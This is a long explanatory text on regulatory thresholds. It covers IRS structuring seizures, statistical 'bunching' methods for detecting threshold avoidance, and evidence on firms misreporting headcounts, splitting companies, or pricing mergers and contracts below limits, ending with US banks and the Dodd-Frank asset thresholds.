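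Only one of the 252 owners with apparently lawful funds took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. At least 37 settlements included a promise, or something close to one, that the government would not prosecute. TIGTA also describes a convenience-store owner with limited English who said that agents and police blocked the door, brought in search dogs and loudly told him to sign his money away. The IRS denied that anyone had been in custody. After the Institute for Justice took his case, he got all his money back.

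Police forces and other agencies also had a financial reason to prefer forfeiture. By September 2015 they had been allotted $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from structuring seizures made since fiscal year 2012.

### The case for enforcement

Richard Weber, who led IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that his staff had never violated the structuring laws. In a response quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, he correctly said that the Bank Secrecy Act "does not differentiate between legal or illegal sources".

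It also makes sense for the statute to work that way, because money from an honest business can still be hidden from the tax authorities. In 39 of the 229 interviews, owners acknowledged wanting to keep their transactions from the government, and some said they had hoped to avoid an audit or stay off the "IRS's radar". Money from a lawful source can also be used for other wrongs. TIGTA mentions cash withdrawals that help someone commit bankruptcy fraud, and MacPherson's deposits seem to have been the last step in an effort to keep assets from an injured person.

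The small number of tax violations is also weaker evidence of innocence than it looks, because the IRS seldom checked. TIGTA found signs of a civil tax examination in only five of the 301 cases. Agents referred just 12 of the 39 owners who admitted hiding transactions to the IRS division that handles small businesses. Some of the 231 owners with no known violation may well have owed tax, but the obvious response was to audit them and collect it. Taking their accounts punished honest and dishonest owners alike, and in most cases the government never found out which they were.

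### The 2014 policy and the 2019 law

On 17 October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. IRS investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. In 2016 the IRS sent about 1,860 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back. TIGTA thought the IRS should return the money in the 231 cases without waiting for owners to ask, since some might be reluctant to deal with the government again.

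An agency can reverse its own policy, so the U.S. Congress wrote the main limit into law in 2019. The *Taxpayer First Act* lets the IRS seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another violation of a criminal law or regulation. After a seizure, the IRS must try to find and notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner then requests a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds, normally within another 30 days, probable cause for both the structuring and the other wrongdoing.

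The restriction limits what the IRS can seize but does not change the offence. The IRS therefore cannot seize the van seller's $27,000 for structuring if she has nothing else to hide, but a prosecutor could still charge her. Hiding money from the tax authorities can still justify a seizure if it conceals a tax crime, though hiding it from a private creditor might not.

### What follows for clauses that rest on purpose

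Tax, merger and procurement law also contain clauses that depend on purpose, and the cash cases show how such clauses can go wrong. Officials who infer purpose from a pattern and act before hearing an explanation are in effect punishing the pattern. Careful wording in the statute won't prevent this unless officials also have evidence of purpose other than the pattern, such as MacPherson's stored cash and earlier bank reports, or a shop's daily takings.

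Purpose tests may also be hardest on people without lawyers. In 166 of the 229 interviews, owners admitted keeping transactions under $10,000. Agents had told only five interviewees about their rights, and most didn't yet know the IRS had taken their money. A well-advised evader would have said nothing or prepared a respectable reason beforehand. Large companies leave emails and board minutes that can reveal their purpose, but they can also pay someone to write down a business reason before they act.

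The 2019 law deals with this partly by requiring evidence of the harm the reports are meant to uncover. This protects honest owners better than a further inquiry into their motives would, but it also lets some people keep money they structured deliberately. Lawmakers can accept that result more easily when the penalty is the loss of a farm's whole bank account than when it is only an order to file the missing report.

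## How can statisticians tell that people are staying under a threshold?

A bank record can't show why a shopkeeper stays below $10,000, but the records of thousands of people can show that some of them are avoiding a threshold. If unusually many cases fall just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, and nothing else changes at that point, some people have probably changed their behavior to stay under it. Economists call the excess below the threshold *bunching*. They use its size to estimate how many people changed their behavior and how burdensome they find the reporting duty, though they usually can't tell which people did so.

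### From a spike to a cost

In the worked example, each unit of size earns a firm 10 a year, and a duty costing 150 a year applies above size 100. Suppose that without the duty there would be 100 firms for every unit of size. If we ignore splitting for now, firms with natural sizes between 100 and 115 stop at 100. An analyst who knows the firms' sizes and what a unit earns can work out the cost of the duty.

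She first plots the number of firms at each size. Then she estimates the *counterfactual*, the distribution there would be without the duty. The usual method is to leave out the sizes around the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the counts on both sides, and extend it across the gap. In this example the curve is a flat line at 100 firms per unit.

| Size | Firms expected without the duty | Firms if all respond | Firms if 40% cannot adjust |
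|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to just under 100 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Exactly 100 | Almost none | 1,500 | 900 |
| Just over 100 to 115 | 1,500 | 0 | 600 |
| Just over 115 to 130 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

If all firms respond, 1,500 are missing above the line and 1,500 extra firms are at it. At 100 firms per unit, they must have come from a band 15 units wide, so the last firm to move had a natural size of 115. That firm was indifferent between stopping and complying, which means the duty costs as much as the 15 units it gave up:

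1,500 ÷ 100 × 10 = 150.

Tax economists already know how much the tax jumps, so they usually work in the other direction, using the spike to estimate how strongly people respond to taxes.

Real distributions are rarely flat, so for Pakistan's income tax, Kleven and Waseem fitted a curve that could bend several times. In his thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which includes a later version of that study, Waseem explains how to choose the range of incomes to leave out of the fit. An analyst can see where the spike below the threshold begins, but the gap above it fades gradually. The analyst therefore extends the range upwards in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the number of people missing above the threshold equals the excess below it. At four of the tax jumps for self-employed people, the gap closed about 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above the threshold.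 The most responsive taxpayers had apparently cut their declared income by around 10%.

### Firms that cannot move

Suppose 40% of firms cannot adjust, perhaps because they have signed long leases or haven't heard of the duty. Then only 900 firms move to the threshold, and the same calculation gives a cost of 90 instead of 150.

The analyst can correct this by looking just above the line. A firm of size 102 would gain 130 by giving up two units to escape the duty, so any firm still there must be unable to adjust or unaware that it should. She expects 500 firms between 100 and 105 but finds 200, which means 40% stayed and 60% responded. Dividing the 900 firms by 0.6 gives the original 1,500 firms and the cost of 150.

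Kleven and Waseem introduced this correction, and it made a large difference in Pakistan, where most self-employed people just above the line had stayed there. In the thesis version, the corrected spikes at those four jumps were two to seven times as large as the originals and nearly equal in size. Most of the variation between the original spikes therefore seems to have come from differences in how easily people could adjust rather than in how much they wanted to.

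The correction assumes that the share of firms that stay put is the same throughout the band, which is probably wrong. A firm of natural size 101 gains 140 by stopping at the line, while one of 114 gains only 10. If reorganising costs 50, only the smaller firm will do it. The share that stays put is then lower just above the line than across the whole band, so the corrected estimate is still too small. Kleven and Waseem therefore treat their result as a lower bound. For an upper bound they use the point where the gap closes, which shows how far the most responsive people moved.

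People may also aim for the threshold and miss, which spreads the spike out. In simulations, *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (2024) found that when people miss in this way, conventional methods may underestimate how strongly they respond and overstate how certain the estimate is.

### Why kinks are harder

A kink gives people much less reason to move. If the duty cost 2 for each unit above 100, instead of 150 all at once, a firm that earned 10 per unit would keep growing. Only firms whose next unit would earn less than 2 would stop at 100. There would also be no gap above 100, because the total burden wouldn't jump there.

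In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for spikes at the kinks in the US income tax. He found one where income tax begins and another at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, but none at any other kink. This doesn't prove that people ignored the other kinks, because a small spike could mean either that they hardly care about the tax or that they care a lot but cannot easily change their income. At a notch, the number of people who remain just above the line helps to distinguish these explanations, but a kink leaves no gap there to measure.

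Some people may also misunderstand the schedule. Gelber and Jones studied the US Earnings Test, which reduces the pensions of some people who keep working, and found signs that people treat its kink as a notch, responding as if crossing the line would cost them far more than it does. An analyst who assumes they understand the rule will therefore overestimate how sensitive they are to it.

### Spikes with other causes

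Lawmakers tend to set thresholds at round numbers, and people tend to report round numbers anyway, so part of a spike at a threshold may come from rounding. In Pakistan, nearly 60% of self-employed taxpayers declared their income in whole thousands, and every tax jump was at a round number. An income of 240,000 rupees is round both by the year and by the month, while 230,000 is round only by the year. Kleven and Waseem therefore measured the spikes at similarly round numbers where the tax didn't change, and subtracted a spike of that size at each tax jump. In the worked example, an analyst who found 1,700 extra firms at 100, but also about 200 extra at 80, 90, 120 and 130, should attribute only 1,500 to the duty.

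Round numbers in data can be real amounts rather than rounded reports. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found spikes in administrative wage data that rounded survey answers couldn't explain. Employers often pay round wages, so accurate records won't remove these spikes.

A *placebo test* checks for such false alarms by repeating the calculation at numbers where no duty begins, such as 90 or 130. The analyst should find a cost close to zero there. If she finds a cost of 40 at several of these numbers, she has little reason to trust an estimate of 50 at the real threshold. *Three Essays in Financial Economics* (Alvero, 2022) includes placebo tests in its estimate of the cost of US bank regulation, which is based on how banks cluster below size thresholds.

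Several duties can also begin at the same threshold. If the 150 consisted of an audit costing 100 and an inspection costing 50, the spike would look the same. Wage earners in Pakistan faced higher tax above 500,000 rupees, and many also had to start filing a return at that point. According to Waseem, an earlier version of the study used a 2008 reform to separate the two and found that the filing duty had little effect.

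The most convincing evidence usually comes from a change in the rule. Most Pakistani companies paid tax of 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was more. The two taxes are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover, and in 2006, 2007 and 2009 there was a large spike of companies at that figure. The government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, and the spike disappeared. In 2010 it doubled the turnover tax rate to 1%, and the spike moved to 2.86%. Companies have no ordinary business reason to aim for a profit rate of 1.43% in one year and 2.86% in another.

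### The curve nobody can observe

Even when a spike clearly comes from the duty, its size may not show how strongly people respond. In the example, 1,500 firms imply a band 15 units wide only if there would have been 100 firms per unit in that stretch without the duty. With 150 per unit, the band is 10 wide and the duty costs 100. With 75, the band is 20 wide and the cost is 200. The analyst can't check how many firms would have been there, because those are the firms that moved.

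*On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection in general form. The *elasticity* is roughly the percentage by which people's taxable income rises when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. The size of a spike depends on both this elasticity and how many people would have been near the line anyway, so an analyst can't work out either from the spike alone. A spike at a kink does prove that people respond, but it is compatible with any positive elasticity if the analyst assumes nothing about the missing part of the distribution. Blomquist and colleagues regard the fitted curve as an extrapolation, however well it matches the data on either side.

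Some economists reply that almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so the assumption does little harm at a small kink. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular, because the width of the stretch depends on the elasticity, which the analyst is trying to find.

To see how much the assumption matters, they returned to Saez's data on married US taxpayers in the 1960s. They assumed only that the unseen part of the distribution stayed between its values at the two edges. The elasticity could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14 when they left out incomes within $1,000 of the kink, and anywhere from 0 to 1.5 when they left out incomes within $4,000. An elasticity of 0 means taxpayers don't respond to the tax at all, while 1.5 means a 10% cut in what they keep of an extra dollar would reduce their taxable income by about 15%. Judging by eye, the researchers thought the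 kink might affect incomes more than $2,000 away, so the range of 0.04 to 0.14 may not be the right one.

Measuring the gap at a notch does not fully solve the problem. Real gaps are seldom empty, unlike the stretch from 100 to 115 in the example, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that a gap identifies the elasticity only if the analyst has also described people's preferences correctly.

This objection is strongest against precise estimates. Song (2024) shows that an analyst can get a single answer by assuming the missing distribution is *analytic*, meaning so smooth that its shape on any stretch determines its shape everywhere else. Weaker assumptions give a range. A range may be enough for a lawmaker who wants to know whether a duty costs firms roughly 150 or roughly 1,500.

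The method also needs many cases. With 100 firms per unit, chance variation in how many firms fall inside the band would usually leave the estimated cost between about 142 and 158. With one firm per unit, only about 15 firms would move, and the estimate could easily be anywhere from 75 to 225. In an industry with only a dozen large firms, there may be too few to plot a distribution, and investigators would learn more from company documents.

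Alvero proposes *fuzzy bunching* for sparse or noisy data. The analyst counts all firms up to each size and compares this running total with the total expected without the duty, rather than looking for a spike at the line. When firms move down to the line, the running total bulges above the expected one. In the worked example, the bulge is a triangle 1,500 firms high at the line and 15 units wide, so its area is 11,250. This area equals the total reduction in size among the 1,500 firms that moved, an average of 7.5 units each. Small random errors in the recorded sizes would blur the spike but should leave this area about the same.

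### Smaller firms or smaller numbers?

A spike doesn't show how many of the 1,500 firms at size 100 limited their growth and how many misreported their size. Saez's spike at the tax credit came only from self-employed people, and he found that a simple model of tax evasion could explain it. But self-employed people can also change their working hours more easily than most employees, so the pattern doesn't establish whether they misreported their income or changed how much they worked.

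A second record of the same quantity can help show whether people are really staying under a threshold or only reporting that they are. Employers' wage reports provided one for Pakistani wage earners, and an analyst of firm size might use payroll taxes or electricity bills. If a firm's electricity use keeps growing while its reported size stays at 100, it probably hasn't stopped growing.

The Pakistani company tax offered another way to separate misreporting from real changes in production. Exaggerating costs lowers a company's tax if it is taxed on profits, but not if it is taxed on turnover. The reward for producing more, however, is almost the same under either tax. To explain the spikes through production alone, Waseem would have needed output elasticities between 15 and 133, which are implausibly high. The thesis concludes that most of the response was misreporting. The spikes were also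 larger among small companies and companies that sold to consumers, whose figures are harder to check.

### Finding firms that split

A firm of 145 that divides into firms of 72 and 73 adds nothing to the spike at 100. Suppose the industry has no firms with natural sizes above 200, splitting costs 60, and every firm chooses its cheapest option. Only the 600 firms with natural sizes from 100 to 106 keep their size at 100. An analyst who measures the spike at exactly 100 will infer a band 6 units wide and a cost of 60. This badly underestimates the cost of the duty, because 60 is the cost of splitting, which was a cheaper way to avoid it.

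The other 9,400 firms would become 18,800 smaller ones with sizes from 53 to 100. If they all split, she would notice a huge gap above the line. But if only 2% did, they would add about eight firms per unit of size below the line, where 100 is normal and chance alone typically moves the count by ten. A smooth curve could easily fit the counts with these extra firms included. A firm could also split unevenly, into 99 and 46 for instance, so some of the firms just below the line may be parts of larger ones.

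To find splits, investigators have to link the companies back together. If a company register lists owners, they can add up the figures for all companies with the same owner and plot the totals, which turns 72 and 73 back into 145. Shared addresses, directors, bank accounts or staff can help when owners have put companies in relatives' names. All of these links produce false matches. One accountant's office may be the registered address of hundreds of unrelated companies, and someone who owns a bakery and a garage may have kept them separate for reasons unrelated to the duty.

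Investigators can allow for such ordinary reasons by comparing owners on either side of the threshold. An owner whose businesses add up to 90 doesn't need to split them to avoid the duty, because it wouldn't apply to her anyway. If 10% of owners whose businesses total 90 have two companies, but 40% of those whose businesses total 120 do, the duty is a likely cause of the difference. The evidence is stronger if the share rises abruptly near the threshold, because most other reasons for having a second company should become more common only gradually as businesses grow.

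A change in the rule can also help. If lawmakers raised the threshold from 100 to 150, owners whose companies had a combined size between those figures would no longer need a second company. Some might merge their companies, but many would probably keep them separate because they had already paid to split them. New businesses would be more informative because their owners could choose under the new rule from the start. Investigators could also look for companies that appeared soon after lawmakers announced a threshold and took over another company's staff or customers.

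## Do firms split up or stay small to avoid duties tied to size?

Many firms avoid duties tied to size, often by changing a number on a form or in a contract rather than by running a smaller business. France has the best-known example, and economists who studied it using different records reached very different conclusions.

### 49 employees in France

In the 2000s, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, in which managers consult staff representatives, and give it a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. The firm also had to create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government details of its employment contracts every month. French tax records from the period show far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

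*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) treats this spike as evidence that firms hold back their growth. It uses tax records from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and concentrates on manufacturers. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the following year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the whole range of firm sizes as well as from the spike. The number of firms usually falls with size in a regular pattern called a power law. In their data, firms with 20 employees are about three and a half times as common as firms with 40. The same pattern resumes some way above 50, but at a lower level, as if every larger firm had shrunk a little. They concluded that the duties cost these larger firms about 2.3% of each worker's wages. In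 their main model, a firm employs about 5% fewer workers when each costs 1% more. A cost of 2.3% would therefore make a firm about 11% smaller if wages stayed the same, and leave about 9% fewer firms at each size well above 50.

The 5% figure depends on an assumption about how quickly a firm becomes less efficient as it grows. Under other assumptions, the cost ranged from 0.7% to 5.9% of wages.

In the main model, the duties cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the burden. Very little of this comes from firms that stop at 49 workers. With flexible wages, the loss from having workers in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP, and almost all the rest is what larger firms spend on complying. The 3.4% loss comes mainly from unemployment, because French wages can't fall far enough to offset the extra cost.

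Garicano and colleagues also considered whether firms were splitting up or lying about their size instead of staying small. The drop in the number of firms at 50 employees appeared among independent firms as well as subsidiaries, so splitting couldn't explain all of it. They doubted that many firms lied, partly because France had one inspector for about every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Hours per worker also rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold, as one would expect if firms were making do with too few people.

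Later work suggests that lying about firm size was common after all. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted each firm's employees from its payroll records, where errors can bring heavy fines. They used the tax form's definition, which averages the number of employees at the end of each quarter, and found that the spike at 49 disappeared.

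About 50% of firms approaching 50 actual employees understated their headcount on the tax form, but the share jumped to about 70% once firms reached 50. Careless counting would not produce a jump at exactly that size. Firms with 50 employees were also unusually likely to leave out exactly one person, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that they declared 49.

Under-reporting their workforce seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council the next year jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared number of employees passed 49, but hardly changed when the real workforce, measured in full-time equivalents as the law required, passed the same point. Trade unions looking for firms without a council could usually see only the declared number, which appears on public websites. Tax inspectors had little reason to check it because it doesn't affect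 a firm's tax, and labour inspectors used other definitions of size.

A false headcount might explain the extra hours. If a firm employs 51 people but declares 49, dividing its true total hours by the declared number overstates the hours each person works by 4%.

The two teams still disagree about some of the facts. Garicano and colleagues saw a faint drop at 50 in payroll headcounts taken on 31 December, while Askenazy and colleagues saw none in a similar count, though for a different year. Garicano and colleagues estimated similar costs from payroll data, because their estimate depends mostly on the lower number of large firms and less on the spike. But their method assumes that firms above the threshold bear the full cost of the duties, and many firms that declared 50 or more employees had no works council.

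On balance, misreporting explains the spike better than firms limiting their hiring does. Firms that under-reported also seem to have grown about as fast as similar firms that didn't. If so, the main loss was that employees went without the councils and profit-sharing they were legally entitled to, not that France had fewer jobs.

A study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the duties discouraged innovation in firms just below 50 employees, according to a summary by ITIF (2021), a US think tank. But Askenazy and colleagues point out that such studies generally use declared headcounts, so some of those firms were probably already over the threshold. Claims about wider harm therefore also need some caution.

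### New companies in Japan

Japan introduced a value-added tax (VAT) in 1989, with a simplified scheme for small businesses that could reduce the tax they paid. A large company could qualify by turning each part of its business into a separate company. In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2009) compared company sizes before and after the tax and found companies clustering just below the scheme's limit.

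Onji attributes the clustering to large firms "masquerading" as several small ones, though some of the clustered companies could instead have limited or under-reported their sales. The working-paper version, Onji (2008), describes the masquerading as pervasive and quick to appear.

The working paper estimates that avoidance accounted for 3.4% of the revenue the government lost through its preferential treatment of small businesses in 1990. The rest presumably came mainly from the tax breaks that lawmakers had intended for small firms. Onji also thought the damage to economic efficiency was probably not severe, which makes sense if the same people kept doing the same work under new company names. The unfairness may have mattered more, because two businesses of the same size could owe different amounts of tax depending on how many companies each owned.

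### Small British firms that want to be taxed

A business in the UK must register for VAT once its turnover passes a threshold. It then charges VAT on its sales and passes the money to the government, but can reclaim the VAT on what it buys. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, linked VAT and company tax records from 2004 to 2014. They found more firms than expected just below the threshold, but almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily.

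Suppose the VAT rate is 20% and a hairdresser charges £60 for a haircut. If she can't raise her price, registering costs her £10 a haircut, less the small amount she reclaims on shampoo and scissors, so she has a good reason to stay below the threshold. A joiner who makes furniture for registered shops may want to register well before he reaches it. He can reclaim the VAT on his timber, and the VAT he adds to his bills costs the shops nothing because they can reclaim it.

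The records fit this explanation. *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016), an earlier version of the study, found that firms that bought more inputs were more likely to register voluntarily and less likely to bunch. The reverse was true of firms that sold mainly to consumers. The effect of competition is less clear. The 2016 version found some evidence that it encourages firms to register, but the published version's theory predicts that it discourages them.

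The 2016 version also found suggestive evidence that some firms stayed below the threshold by under-reporting their sales. Under-reporting would cost the government tax and give dishonest firms an advantage over honest competitors, but customers would still get their haircuts. If firms turned customers away instead, the economy would lose the work as well.

Either way, the overall response seems small. *VAT notches* (Liu and Lockwood, 2015), an even earlier version, estimates the elasticity of the VAT base at 0.09 to 0.18, so a 10% cut in what firms keep would shrink the base by about 1 to 2%.

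### Mergers that officials never hear about

US law requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before a large merger, so that officials can challenge it if it would harm competition. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes a reform that took effect in 2001, which raised the minimum size for notification from $15 million to $50 million and removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares acquired.

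In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) found that among deals that no longer needed a notification, antitrust investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes practically all of this rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny.

Many of these firms were apparently making deals they would have avoided if officials had been watching, and they didn't have to split a deal or change its price. The usual methods can easily miss this response, because the extra mergers can be anywhere under the new limit and need not bunch just below it. Wollmann could detect them because the threshold had moved.

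Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected to the 2019 study on the reasonable grounds that more mergers between competitors do not necessarily mean less competition. For example, two small competitors might merge and become efficient enough to challenge a larger one.

Wollmann's research on dialysis clinics answers the objection for one industry. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, unreported dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, made local markets more concentrated and lowered the quality of care. Reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought estimated benefits of about $2 billion and cost about $10 million. Patients generally need a clinic near home, so even a tiny merger can leave them with little choice. Benefits this large relative to the cost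 would be surprising in an industry where customers can buy from anywhere in the country.

Other companies changed the price of a deal to avoid having to report it. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification thresholds. Contracts for these deals tended to give the companies more freedom to negotiate and assign a low value.

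Suppose the threshold is $50 million and a buyer would pay $53 million for a company. The buyer might pay $48 million now and promise another $5 million if sales hold up, or offer the company's managers well-paid jobs in return for a lower price. The buyer spends about the same amount, but the deal's official value is more likely to be under $50 million.

The 40% applies only to deals just below the line and doesn't measure how many mergers avoid review overall. But these deals seem to have affected customers. Kepler and colleagues found that profit margins and product prices rose afterwards, both at the buyers and at their competitors. Efficiency savings might explain higher margins at the buyer, but they would not normally lead its competitors to raise their prices.

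A merger can cause harm even if nobody manipulated its price. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, by Aggarwal and Baxamusa, examines unreported purchases of publicly traded companies, whose value is hard to disguise. Compared with reported mergers, these purchases were followed by lower spending on research and equipment, fewer patents and greater concentration in the industry. A rule against artificial prices would not have affected them, because their value really was below the threshold. Lawmakers could make such deals reportable only by lowering the threshold or choosing a better measure of which mergers are dangerous.

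### Contracts priced just under the tender limit

Public bodies also keep contracts below thresholds. Many countries let officials award small contracts with little or no competition but require an open tender for large ones. An official who wants to choose the supplier therefore has a reason to keep the contract's value below the limit.

A Czech reform let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below new limits. *Manipulation of procurement contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contracts then bunched just below those limits. The bunching was clear for construction and services but weaker for goods, perhaps because the price of office chairs is easier to check than the cost of repairing a particular bridge. The manipulated contracts were about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which doesn't prove corruption but makes it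 much harder to rule out.

Spanish officials also seem to have split contracts. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer* describes an investigation by the Spanish foundation Civio, which found that some public bodies appeared to have paid one supplier large sums for a single project through a series of small contracts. Splitting a project this way is illegal in Spain. Almost 10% of the contracts were within €100 of the legal limit for awards without an open tender.

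Avoiding a procedure doesn't always produce worse results in public buying, because the procedure may do harm. Carril (2022), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied US federal contracts around a threshold that the government had changed. Stricter oversight above the threshold led officials to reduce the value of some contracts and abandon other purchases, and the contracts under more scrutiny performed worse. In Italy, contracts that officials had moved below a limit attracted fewer bidders but had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. So some officials may keep a contract small to help a friend, and others to get the work finished on time.

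### Why the response varies

How much firms avoid a threshold depends first on how much they would lose by crossing it. British joiners register for VAT early because they gain from it, while hairdressers lose money by registering. Managers may also have reasons that don't appear in the accounts. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that some French managers under-reported their staff because they didn't want to share control with a works council, or because they expected to have more than 50 employees only briefly. A 2019 law weakened the second reason by delaying some duties until a firm has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row.

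Firms also tend to choose the cheapest way to stay below a threshold. A French firm could have split in two, but the halves would have needed separate accounts and proof that they operated independently, so it was much easier to report 49 employees on a form. In Japan, forming another company was apparently cheap enough for many large firms, and the parties to a merger could rewrite a contract they were already negotiating. Limiting growth costs more for all but the firms nearest the threshold, which may be why these studies provide much better evidence of other responses.

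The chance of getting caught also matters. The same French employers reported their staff numbers in two places, and the spike appeared only in the figure that nobody was likely to check. Public scrutiny may have a similar effect on officials. In Italy, public bodies run by appointed officials bunched contracts below the limits, but, according to VoxEU, the bunching disappeared where officials were elected.

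Some size thresholds have little visible effect. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of labour rules in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found slower growth just below the thresholds but little change in the overall distribution of firm sizes. They suggest this may be due to overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or poor data. Uneven enforcement could also create a spike below a threshold, because a firm that expects an inspector to check only one number has a reason to falsify it. But a firm that expects no inspection can grow past the threshold and ignore the duty without adding to any spike, so a smooth distribution is weak evidence that firms are complying.

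Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the French authorities use payroll records to enforce the 50-employee rules. An employer that left someone off them to avoid a works council would risk a fine for every missing entry. It could still limit its hiring or split into separate companies, but both would cost more than changing a number on a tax form.

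## How did banks respond to the Dodd-Frank asset thresholds?

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, imposed new requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Afterward, more US banks stayed just below that size and fewer grew past it. Many French employers apparently shrank only on paper, but a bank can't easily do that because it files a balance sheet with its regulators every quarter and they send examiners to check it. To stay under a threshold, a bank generally has to take fewer deposits, make fewer loans or sell some of its assets. Bank data are therefore more useful than French payroll data for finding firms that really limit their growth or shrink to stay under a threshold.

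### What began at $10 billion and $50 billion

*Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang, 2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, describes what changed for a bank when its assets passed $10 billion. The bank came under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency that enforced 19 sets of consumer rules and had a 924-page manual for its examiners. After four consecutive quarters above $10 billion, the bank also had to run an annual *stress test*, which forecasts a bank's losses and capital in a bad economy, and publish the results.

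The most expensive change for many banks was probably a cap on the fee a shop pays to a customer's bank when the customer uses a debit card. In 2011 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, limited this fee to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. That was about half the previous average. On a $40 purchase, the limit is 23 cents. A bank that used to collect 46 cents, and whose customers made 30 million such purchases a year, would lose about $7 million a year. The cap is a notch because it applies to all of a bank's debit-card purchases once the bank crosses the threshold. Fed economists estimated that it cost the affected banks about $10 billion a year in total, even after accounting for increases in other fees.

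Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had further duties. The Fed supervised them more closely and required more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and more liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). They also faced further stress tests and had to write a *living will* each year, a plan for winding themselves up if they failed. The capital and liquidity rules became stricter at $250 billion.

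### Fewer banks crossed $10 billion

Morgan and Yang counted *bank-quarters*, one for each bank in each quarter, over roughly five years before and five years after Dodd-Frank. Of the bank-quarters between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, 48% were under $10 billion before the act and 77% were afterwards. They found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Slow growth after the financial crisis probably doesn't explain the shift, because it should have affected banks with $8 billion too.

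They also took banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets and checked whether each one spent the next four quarters above $10 billion. That happened in 25 of 167 cases before the act and 16 of 217 afterwards, a fall from 15% to about 7%. At the earlier rate, it would have happened in about 32 cases after the act instead of 16.

The same bank can appear in these figures many times. One that sat at $9.8 billion for five years would account for 20 bank-quarters, so the shift may reflect far fewer decisions than bank-quarters. The usual form of the statistical test that Morgan and Yang applied treats every observation as independent, which probably makes their result look more certain than it is. But Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) also found evidence that banks near the new thresholds changed their behaviour to avoid the costs of crossing, according to Siedlarek and Wang's Federal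 Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026).

Some banks below $10 billion may only have been waiting to cross the threshold through a big merger, and Morgan and Yang mention stories of banks that did so. This makes sense if the new duties carry a fixed cost. A bank that grows gradually past the threshold must pay that cost before it has much extra business to cover it, while a merger brings in the extra business all at once. A waiting bank can keep its deposits down by offering savers a slightly worse rate. If many banks did this, the threshold only delayed their growth and then encouraged them to grow in a single jump.

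### What did staying below cost them?

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimates how costly banks found the duties, using fuzzy bunching, the method for sparse data from Alvero's thesis. According to Siedlarek and Wang's summary, the duties cost a bank just above $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year. Only about $1 million of this came from the duties that began at $50 billion, and the rest came from those that began at $10 billion.

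These sums are small for a bank with $50 billion in assets. If it earned 1% a year on those assets, its profit would be $500 million. All the duties together would cost 0.8% of that profit, and the $50 billion threshold alone would cost 0.2%.

Alvero and colleagues concluded that the costs were substantial but well below what banks had reported. Banks still give much higher figures for today's thresholds. Reuters reported in *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) that banks say crossing $100 billion can cost tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, stress-testing systems and reporting. The two estimates can't be compared directly because they concern different thresholds with different duties, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

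Banks may overstate what the rules cost them, partly because a bank asking for lighter rules has no incentive to give a low figure. They may also count a compliance department's whole budget without subtracting what they gain from it. A bank with $100 billion in assets would presumably want someone to forecast its losses in a recession even if no law required it. Its real burden is the extra money it spends because of the law, minus any benefit it gets from that spending.

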